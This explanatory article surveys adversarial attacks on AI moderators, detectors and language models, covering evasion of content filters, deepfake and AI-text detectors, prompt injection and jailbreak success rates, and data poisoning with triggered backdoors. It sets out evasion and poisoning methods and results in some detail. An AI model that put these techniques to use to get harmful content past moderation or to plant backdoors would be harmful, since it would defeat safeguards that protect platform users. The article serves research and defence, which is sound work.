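# Attacks on the AI Systems That Produce and Assess Information

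## The systems in question and what counts as an attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on programs that learn from examples, and of defences against those attacks. Its first practical targets were spam filters. The field has grown because these programs now handle much of the information people see. They remove posts from social networks, flag faked images, answer questions using the web, and score essays and scientific papers. Anyone who can manipulate such a program can also affect the people who rely on it.

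The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers attacks that exploit the statistical way these programs learn and work. A hacker who takes over the server running a model may do just as much damage, but that is a matter of conventional security, which the taxonomy doesn't cover.

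### From input to output

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which it uses to calculate an output from an input.

The simplest case is the automated moderator, a model that allows a post, blocks it or sends it to a person. Its developer first collects posts that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A training algorithm runs each post through the model, measures how far the output is from the label (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes, the weights reflect whatever patterns separated the two groups in the examples, including patterns that no person would think relevant. The developer tests the model on posts not used in training and then deploys it.

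The system outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses thresholds that determine what happens to each post. For example, the operator might remove posts above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person, and publish the rest. A lower threshold catches more bad posts but also blocks more innocent ones. Detectors of faked images or machine-written text work the same way with different labels. An attacker only needs to get the score across a threshold, so moving a post from 0.91 to 0.89 is enough to save it from automatic removal.

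A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one and adds it to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries, which matters when counting attacks.

Training a language model takes two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next token across a huge body of web text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Post-training is shorter and turns the result into an assistant. Their example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which people wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate and then compared alternative answers. A second model learned from the comparisons to predict which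 answer people would prefer, and OpenAI adjusted the language model towards answers that scored well with it. The ingredients have changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, whose knowledge stops at June 2026, lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training.

AI search makes up for that cut-off. A search program finds web pages that seem relevant to a question and puts their text into the language model's input, along with the question and the operator's instructions. The model writes an answer from all of it. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) describes trusted instructions and untrusted content as sharing one natural-language context, with no reliable separation between them.

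Systems that score or rank are either trained scorers or LLM judges. A trained scorer is built like the moderator, but its labels are grades. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a text and written criteria and returns a grade or a preference. In both cases, the operator sorts by the result or sets a cut-off.

### An imaginary news-answer service

Imagine a service that answers readers' questions about the news. Readers can also post comments and submit articles. A post filter scores each comment and removes the worst. A language model that another company trained on web text writes the answers, using current pages supplied by a search component. An LLM judge grades the submitted articles, and the highest-graded go on the front page.

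In an evasion attack on the filter, the attacker alters a comment so that the finished model misjudges it. Poisoning plants material in the language model's training data. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Source manipulation plants claims in the pages that the search component reads, and it is most likely to succeed in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text into a page or an article, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Gaming raises an article's grade without improving what the grade should measure.

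### From spam filters to altered images

Vassilev and colleagues trace early work back to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Practical work began in 2004, when two groups (Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek) showed that spammers could fool the filters then in use. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and compared the sum with a threshold. A spammer could therefore keep the sales pitch and offset it by adding words that the filter counted as innocent. Attacks on the learning process followed in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters.

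In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, found a general method for making a trained model give a wrong answer. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a change in the input, using the same calculus by which training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Given an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. For neural networks that classify images, δ turned out to be so small that people saw no difference, and Szegedy's group called the altered images adversarial examples.

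The discovery mattered because these networks were far more accurate than the old spam filters but still vulnerable. Both groups, however, needed access to the model's weights. Later researchers attacked models without the weights, either by sending queries and observing the answers or by developing an attack on a substitute model and then using it on the target.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of the attack (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

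An attacker's goal may be availability, integrity, privacy or misuse. Attackers who target availability want to stop other people from using the system, and those who target privacy want its training data or inner details. Misuse, which the taxonomy adds for generative models, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. Integrity matters most where information is at stake. Attackers who target it want the system to depart from its purpose and produce output that suits them.

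An attacker's capabilities are the parts of the system that the attacker can access or control. All readers of the news-answer service have query access, meaning they can send inputs and see the outputs, and they control the wording of their own comments. The owner of a website that the search component reads has what the taxonomy calls resource control. Anyone whose pages a developer's crawler collects can control some of the training data, though few of them know whether their pages were included. The company that supplied the model controls the model itself, as does anyone who can pass off a doctored copy as genuine.

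An attacker's knowledge of the system can be white-box (everything, including the weights), black-box (little or nothing, with at most the ability to send queries), or gray-box (somewhere in between). White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to an ordinary commenter's situation. Attackers can gain knowledge without the operator noticing, however. If the news-answer service built its filter on a model whose weights anyone can download, a commenter who guesses this can practise attacks on their own copy of the model.

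A usable threat model is therefore specific. The attacker might be a campaign that wants one false story online for the two days before a vote. It has fifty accounts, sees only whether each comment appears, and loses an account after a few blocks. The attacker might instead be a contractor who labels training posts for the filter's developer. A filter that stands up well to the campaign could still be vulnerable to the contractor.

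### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The conditions do most of the work. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, though the attack itself has not improved. The paper covers jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the attacker wants.

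Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for a model from late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% within ten and over 99% within a hundred. This is probably because some targets fail early and others hold up however long the attacker keeps trying. The formula therefore cannot reliably convert the success rate for one attempt into the rate for a hundred.

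Published comparisons of attacks can mislead when they count successes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which a new jailbreak scored 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat and an older one 31%. The 89% counted the best of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the 31% relied on a single answer. They then sent each request, unaltered, fifty times to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

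The attacker's access moves the number just as far. Anthropic reported these prompt injection results for Claude Fable 5.1, all without the extra detectors (probes) that the company adds in its products:

| Setting | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Fixed set of 1,804 collected attacks, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Mixed tasks | Same set, 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Web browser | Attacks first made against an older Claude model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
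| Screen control | Program optimised on the test scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding | Program optimised on the test scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Stronger version of that program, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |

A reader could accurately quote 0.1% or 95% (38 of 40) for the same product. Anthropic calls the threat model behind the optimised attacks deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the exact target and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. The company also warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still fail against new ones. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, are a harder and more informative test.

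Results for a single product can involve more than one model. A safety classifier passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the stronger coding attacker succeeded only through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Results also depend on the setting, though not always in the same direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, it reported a success rate of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth.

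The test sets used to measure a model also change. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a prompt injection success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September figures for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and testers began to include the hand-over to older models.

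An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). One kind translates requests into languages that are scarce on the web. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a program that looked for stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% when judged by a larger language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

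A judge that errs more on one model than on another can even create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two models that an attack truly beats half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The judge catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one model, and 76% and 16% on the other. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, and the second model looks safer than the first for no reason at all.

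They conclude that two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same thing and the judge measures it equally well for both. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that most attacks are families of variants, so a comparison must also account for how widely success varies within each family, which a single figure leaves out.

### What "vulnerable" means

A system is vulnerable, relative to a threat model, if an attacker who fits that model can make it produce outputs that the operator would reject, using no more resources than the attacker would be willing to spend.

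Whether something counts as an attack depends on what the system's operator wants, which need not match the truth. If the operator of the news-answer service wants slanted answers and gets them, readers have a grievance, but nobody has attacked the system. The significance of an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. A rate of 0.1% is useless to an author with one article to submit, but it is enough for a spammer who can post ten thousand comments and expect about ten to survive, as long as the service does not close the accounts first.

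*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) separates inherent risks, such as mistakes and flaws in the implementation, from adversarial risks, which require a motivated opponent. A filter's error rate measures how often it misjudges the comments it ordinarily receives, while its vulnerability depends on how it handles comments an opponent chooses. A filter that misjudges one ordinary comment in a thousand may fail every time against someone who has learned which ones it misjudges. Conversely, an inaccurate filter whose mistakes follow no pattern may give an attacker little to exploit, though an attacker who makes many attempts will still get something through.

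Invented answers, or hallucinations, also count as ordinary error. Anthropic found that when answering factual questions from memory, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave both more wrong answers and more right ones than its predecessor, Mythos 5, because it declined to answer less often. No attacker caused those errors. If somebody plants a false claim on a web page and the news-answer service repeats it, the answer might look exactly like a hallucination to a reader, so telling the two apart means tracing where the claim came from.

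Finally, using an uncompromised model to cause harm is different from attacking it. Someone who has a language model write two hundred fake letters to the editor has not attacked that model if its restrictions allow such work. Anthropic tests such malicious use separately from prompt injection, where the person giving the task is innocent and a third party interferes. Jailbreaks are a borderline case. The user seeks the harm but has to defeat the owner's restrictions to cause it, so the NIST taxonomy counts a jailbreak as an attack, as does the definition above. The two hundred letters become an attack on the news-answer service once their sender starts rewording them to get past its filter.

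## Evasion: content altered so that a filter misjudges it

When the news-answer service's filter blocks a comment, the commenter can change a few words and post it again. If the new version gets through and readers still understand it the same way, the commenter has evaded the filter.

To put this exactly, let f(x) be the filter's score for an item x, τ the score at which the operator blocks an item, and A(x) the set of altered versions that the attacker is able and willing to use. Starting from an item with f(x) ≥ τ, the attacker looks for an x′ in A(x) such that

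f(x′) < τ,

while a person still understands from x′ what they would have understood from x.

With images, researchers usually let A(x) contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, assuming that people won't notice or care about such changes. This set is easy to compute with, and for some models it is possible to prove that no picture in it changes the decision. With text, no formula identifies the sentences that mean the same as a given sentence, so researchers have to ask people or another model whether the meaning has changed, and the results depend heavily on how they ask.

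### How small changes add up

Suppose a filter multiplies each of an item's 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. It converts the score into a probability that the item breaks the rules, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and blocks the item if p is above 0.5. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An item that scores 1.5 has p = 0.82, so the filter blocks it.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each of these shifts takes only 0.002 off the score, but there are 1,000 of them:

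1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0.

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.38, and the item passes the filter. If the features run from 0 to 1, no feature has moved by more than 2% of its range. In general, shifting every feature by ε can move the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With more features, an attacker can therefore move the score further without making any single change larger.

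The same filter can be very accurate on ordinary items. If the 1,000 shifts had random directions, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.06. That is about a thirtieth of the change the attacker achieved, and far too little to bring a score of 1.5 below zero. Almost none of the random variation in a test set of ordinary posts lines up with the weights, so high accuracy on that set doesn't show that the filter is safe from this attack.

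Close to any given input, a neural network behaves roughly as if it were adding up weighted features, and calculus supplies the weights (the gradient). The simplest attack shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. A stronger one takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both on a small network that read handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, shifts of up to 0.05 left accuracy at about 94% or higher. At 0.15, accuracy was 60.20% under the one-step attack and 32.47% under the repeated one, and at 0.30 it was 1.72% and 0.41%. A shift of 0.30 is nearly a third of the way from black to white, so a person would notice the smudging but could still read the digit.

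Their experiment on text went differently. They trained a spam filter to 98.75% accuracy, then tested it on spam messages altered using a short, fixed list of edits, such as swapped characters and extra spaces. None of the examples they showed changed from spam to acceptable. They did not search for edits that would work, so the experiment shows only that careless edits fail. A word cannot be changed by 0.02, as a pixel value can, and an ordinary poster does not have the filter's weights, so the practical way to attack a text filter is to try an edit, see whether the message gets through, and try again.

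### Rewriting posts until they pass

In August 2026, Jian, Cui and colleagues at Alibaba automated that process in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 posts that got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms and that users later reported. The posts contained gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, spam, and advertising that lures users elsewhere. Professional moderators recorded each post's real meaning and how its author had disguised it, for instance with sound-alike words, split characters or coded expressions. The researchers then grouped the posts into 229 clusters by meaning and disguise.

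In each round of the attack, a language model rewrites every post in a cluster using the same strategy. The moderator under test judges each rewrite and gives a reason, and a judging model compares the rewrite with the original to score how much of the harmful meaning survives. Another model uses these results to diagnose whether the strategy was too plain or too obscure, then proposes a new one, which the program keeps only if the cluster's overall score improves. After 12 rounds, a rewrite counts as a success if the moderator passes it and it scores at least 0.5 out of 1 for surviving meaning.

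Jian and colleagues tested 13 moderators, seven of which were leading language models given written moderation rules. The table compares how often each of these models passed the original posts with how often the attack succeeded after 12 rounds.

| Moderator | Original posts passed | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
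| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The first column is high because people had already disguised these posts well enough to beat a platform's moderation. A test on a fixed collection of posts would have given only these figures. The gap between the columns is the effect of letting the attacker respond, and most of it appeared within the first few rounds. Abusive posts got through least often, at 62.5% on average, and pornographic posts most often, at 91.7%.

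The other six moderators were three small open models, each in its original form and in a version with extra safety training on 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful. The training made little difference to the attack's success rate, which fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% against Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The training posts were a fixed set, and the attack went on to use disguises they did not contain.

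All of these figures depend on a language model's judgment that the rewrites were still readable, so Jian and colleagues checked that judgment against people. Human annotators read 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator and decided whether each still conveyed the harmful meaning. They agreed with the model on 228 of the 272 rewrites it had called readable (84%), but they could also understand 128 of the 166 it had called unreadable (77%). The researchers therefore describe their success rates as a lower bound. That description is a little generous, because if 84% of the counted successes are real, the average of 80.3% falls to about 67%, and the wrongly discarded rewrites make up the difference only if nearly all the remaining posts also got past the moderator. If the error rates hold across the seven leading models, the true average is between 67% and 82%, still far above the 38.4% on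 the original posts.

The attacker in this experiment had advantages that most posters lack. It saw the moderator's reasons, whereas a real platform may only remove the post, and it could break the rules repeatedly without losing an account. Its success also depended on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter, 39.9% with the smaller Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused to produce harmful rewrites or made them harmless. Real attackers can choose the rewriter that works best. They also don't need to practise on the model they are targeting. When Jian and colleagues took the final rewrites made against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and sent them to one of the other two, 49% to 55% succeeded at the first attempt.

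The experiment measures how easily a determined author can get past the moderator. It includes no innocent posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. An operator would also need to know how many ordinary users a stricter moderator would wrongly block.

### Harm that people see and moderators miss

In EvoHarmBench, the wording disguises the harmful content. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a study for the USENIX Security conference, instead changed how the text looked. They placed a short harmful sentence inside a friendly review, such as one of a hotel, and used emphasis and layout to make the harmful words stand out. A person reads those words together as a sentence, but the LLM moderator receives a sequence of tokens in which a few harmful words are scattered among praise. Unlike a hidden instruction to an automated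 reviewer, the text contains no commands for the moderator.

To find legible designs among 108 candidates, the researchers first ran an online survey in which 120 participants compared pairs of designs and said which made the harmful content easier to recognise. Another 250 people read samples in the best 21 designs and typed out whatever harmful words they found. This left ten designs that at least 80% of readers could recognise.

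The study then tested 13 moderation systems, including Google's Perspective API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They caught between 45% and 100% of the harmful sentences before alteration, depending on the system and the kind of harm. With a single attempt per sentence, the design that readers recognised most often (92% of the time) cut detection to below 17% in every case, and often to zero. With up to three attempts per sentence, detection fell below 1% while more than 86% of readers still recognised the harm. Older attacks that misspell words or replace letters with look-alikes got between 5% and 63% of sentences past the same systems.

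Much of the evasion came from dilution, mixing the harmful words into harmless text. Against Perspective, dilution alone achieved about 70% evasion, and adding the visual cues raised this to 99%. Lowering the blocking threshold did not fix the systems that output a score, because they then flagged too much harmless text.

Participants knew to look for harmful content, so someone scrolling past would probably notice less of it. They were not simply reporting harm everywhere, since in control surveys with only harmless text they reported it about 3% of the time. Several of the systems are old, and newer ones may do better, but any moderator that processes only the text lacks the visual cue that people use. Giving the moderator an image of the post as it appears on the screen would supply that cue, but it would cost more per post and expose the moderator to the pixel attacks described above.

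### Faked images and video

Deepfake detectors look for traces that image generators leave behind, many of them too faint for people to see. An attacker can alter those traces without changing anything that matters to viewers.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested how much an attacker needs to know about a detector to fool it. They attacked five detectors of altered faces, dating from 2017 to 2023, changing each colour value by at most about 3.5% of its range. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the same model trained on the same data. Success fell to 89.8% when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a different model trained on the same data, and to 66.7% when the training data differed too. Part of that last figure is ordinary error, because the researchers counted every attacked image that the detector got wrong,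 and the detectors were already much worse on unfamiliar data without an attack. Training the detectors on attacked images helped on familiar data, but some versions of this training made them easier to fool on other data.

These detectors are fairly old, but newer ones are vulnerable too. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against an attack published in 2024. The attacker adjusts the image generator itself until its pictures get past a stand-in detector, rather than adding noise to finished pictures. Accuracy under attack ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%. One detector that had scored 100% on a standard collection scored 50% under attack, which is no better than guessing.

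Those falls overstate the attack's effect, at least for D³, the best of the seven. D³ scored 81.9% on the attacked pictures and 80.8% on fakes that researchers had built to control for content and image quality, without trying to fool a detector, so it had trouble with unfamiliar fakes in general. Shahjahan and colleagues raised its accuracy under attack to 97.15% by adding statistical measurements that the attack had left undisturbed. The attack was already two years old and did not account for these measurements, so the 97.15% does not apply to an attacker who knows about them.

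Much of the damage to the traces that detectors look for happens without an attacker, because pictures lose detail whenever somebody compresses, shrinks or reposts them. Researchers usually measure a detector's performance with the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the detector that their own company, BitMind, sells. Its AUC was 0.936 on original images and 0.799 after shrinking. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on degraded face images with 337 participants, in which the winning team reached an AUC of 0.917 on a secret test set. Because the organisers fixed the kinds of damage in advance, the contest shows how well detectors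 can cope with degraded images. An attacker who adapts to the winning detector would be a harder test.

### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text may not detect machine writing as such. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had two versions of Llama-3-8B continue human-written passages from their opening sentences. One version had only been through pretraining, and the other had also had the post-training that makes an assistant. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rated the assistant's text 30.3% and 17.1% likely to be human, and the other version's text 96.7% and 98.8%, though neither had been disguised. The detectors seem to respond largely to the habits that post-training instils, so anything that removes those habits will tend to remove the evidence they rely on.

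Rewriting AI-generated text sometimes makes it harder to detect and sometimes easier. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of such text, cites an experiment in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained detectors by 12 to 13 points, though the changes were not meant to evade them. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), however, light rewriting by a small language model never made ChatGPT text harder to tell from human text and often made it easier, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting moved the scores towards the middle of the range, where the detectors are uncertain.

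Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure detection. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on paraphrased text. The AUC rose for five of them, meaning they ranked machine text above human text more reliably than before paraphrasing. But at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of human documents, all nine caught fewer machine texts. The AUC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of machine texts it caught at that threshold fell from 74% to 68%. The share caught at a strict threshold is the relevant measure for a school or publisher that must keep false accusations rare.

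Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms worked much better as an attack, cutting the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. Binoculars is one of several detectors that measure how predictable each word is, and rarer synonyms make a text less predictable. Two detectors trained on labelled examples lost much less, but they had caught only about a quarter of the machine texts to begin with. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) found a similar pattern when they combined detectors. The combinations that included Binoculars scored best but also lost most under paraphrasing.

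Shill and Nandi also made the same edits to human writing, which most earlier tests had left unaltered. Inserting invisible characters caused one detector to flag 98% of the human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. On a second collection, two detectors flagged all 1,440 documents. Honest writers could trigger this by accident, since formatting and correction tools change text in ways the author may not see. A simple program that strips out invisible characters before scoring brought the 98% back to 1%. Such a program can't reverse synonym substitutions, because the detector has no record of the original words.

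### Does the message have to stay legible?

Evasion arguably limits itself. A scam makes money only if its victims understand it, so each layer of disguise loses the attacker some readers, and a good enough filter can learn to interpret anything the victims can understand.

Some evidence suggests that disguising content from a filter can also make it harder for people to understand. In Yang and colleagues' survey, designs that masked letters were among the least recognisable. In EvoHarmBench, early rewrites were often either plain enough for the moderator to catch or too garbled for people to follow. Disguising content with slang also excludes people who don't know it, which matters more to a spammer who wants to reach everyone than to a dealer whose customers know the code.

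However, the argument depends on people and filters reading the same thing, and the typographic study shows that they don't always. In that study, visual cues that made the harm easier for people to recognise also raised evasion from about 70% to 99%, so attackers did not have to choose between being understood and evading the filter. A filter might learn to use the same cues, but it won't do so just because people can read them, and attackers can meanwhile look for another difference between how people and filters read.

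The argument is weaker still for detectors of machine-written text and of deepfakes, because there the attacker needs to hide the content's origin, not its message. A student who submits a machine-written essay wants the teacher to understand every word. If evading these detectors has a drawback for the attacker, it should be damage to the content. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, looked for such damage in the output of 11 commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written. They checked whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks survived.

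Each of the 11 services changed or lost at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual speech. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. These errors matter to anyone who publishes the result without reading it, but they were not clearly a consequence of evading detection. Seven commercial detectors rated one service's text 87% human on average, and that service altered details in 35% of documents. Another service's text was rated only 13% human, and it altered details in 55%. Across the 11, services that evaded detection better tended to do somewhat more damage, but the correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An attacker can also fix most of the errors by checking the facts afterwards.

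### Human review as a second line

Platforms rarely rely on the model alone. The news-answer service, for example, sends comments that score between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. Reviewers are well placed to catch disguised comments because the disguise has to leave the meaning readable. The main doubt about Yang and colleagues' recognition rates is that participants were looking for harm, but reviewers' job is also to look for harm.

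The weakness of human review is that reviewers see only the comments the filter scores as doubtful. An attacker who gets a comment's score down to 0.5 therefore avoids both the reviewer and the automatic block. Reports from readers don't have this weakness, because they start with a person who has understood the post. Readers reported all 5,002 posts in EvoHarmBench, but only after the posts had reached them. Sending reviewers a random sample of passed comments, regardless of score, would catch some of the remaining evasions and let the operator estimate roughly how many there are.

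Where violations are rare, widening the band that goes to reviewers quickly gives them a lot of genuine content to check. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos, BitMind's detector caught 24% of the fakes in a collection from social media. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. Reviewers would get 24 fakes and 99 genuine videos, and the other 76 fakes would get through. The reviewers may also be unable to tell which of the 123 videos are fake, because a good fake looks genuine even to a careful viewer. Human review is therefore a much better safeguard for moderating abusive comments, which careful readers can recognise, than for detecting fakes, where reviewers need other evidence, such as where the video came from.

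### The dissident and the censor

Suppose a government requires every platform to block criticism of its leaders, and a dissident writes about a banned protest in a code of puns and sound-alike words. The automated moderator allows the post, and readers who know the code understand it. This is evasion under the definition at the start of this section, with the censor as its victim, and the dissident uses the same techniques as gambling sites.

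The earlier definition of "attack" depends on the operator's aim, not on whether the content is harmful. If the word covered only harmful cases, nobody could say whether a given post was an attack, or measure a moderator's attack success rate, without first deciding whether the rule it broke was just. Under this definition, the word does not imply blame, and robustness is not good in itself. The same method for stopping Jian and colleagues' rewriting loop would protect shoppers from fraud on one platform and block the dissident's puns on another.

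The dissident's threat model still differs from the spammer's. A spammer can make twelve attempts and lose a few accounts. For the dissident, one blocked post may lead to a visit from the police, so the relevant success rate is that of the first attempt. Testing rewrites on another model first is safer, but when Jian and colleagues transferred rewrites from one moderator to another, about half failed. The code must also be clear enough for supporters to read, so an informer can read it too, as can a human censor who has learned it.

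## Poisoning: planting material in training data

Poisoning changes a model's weights, because the model is trained on the planted material. The attacker may never send the finished model an input, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the effect. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, so a commenter who gets past the news-answer service's filter has to disguise the next comment too, and the operator can undo the damage by deleting whatever got through.

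Planted material can give a model a backdoor or a false belief. A model with a backdoor responds to ordinary inputs much as it would have if trained on clean data, but it produces output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoor in the news-answer service's language model might make it praise a certain company only when the question contains a certain phrase. A false belief needs no trigger, so the model might tell any reader who asks about a politician that she has a criminal record, because that claim appeared many times in its training data.

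Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, fit both into one scheme by allowing a trigger that changes nothing. They count topics and writing styles as possible triggers, as well as fixed strings. They distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies only data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also trains the model and passes it on. The experiments below mostly concern data poisoning, which anyone who can publish on the web can attempt.

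Pretraining is the obvious target, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Developers choose post-training data more carefully, but they don't always make it themselves. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that the datasets and saved copies of models that developers use for post-training may be poisoned.

### How many documents an attack needs

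Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that means planting 260 million tokens of poison, and larger models would require more. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

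The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Training every combination three times produced 72 models. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. The attack worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as a text's tokens become less probable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text.

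Poisoning the training data with 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

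The way models are trained offers a plausible explanation. Each training document adjusts the weights to better predict its own text. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they only weakly counteract what the model learned about it from the poisoned ones. More clean text may still weaken a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker.

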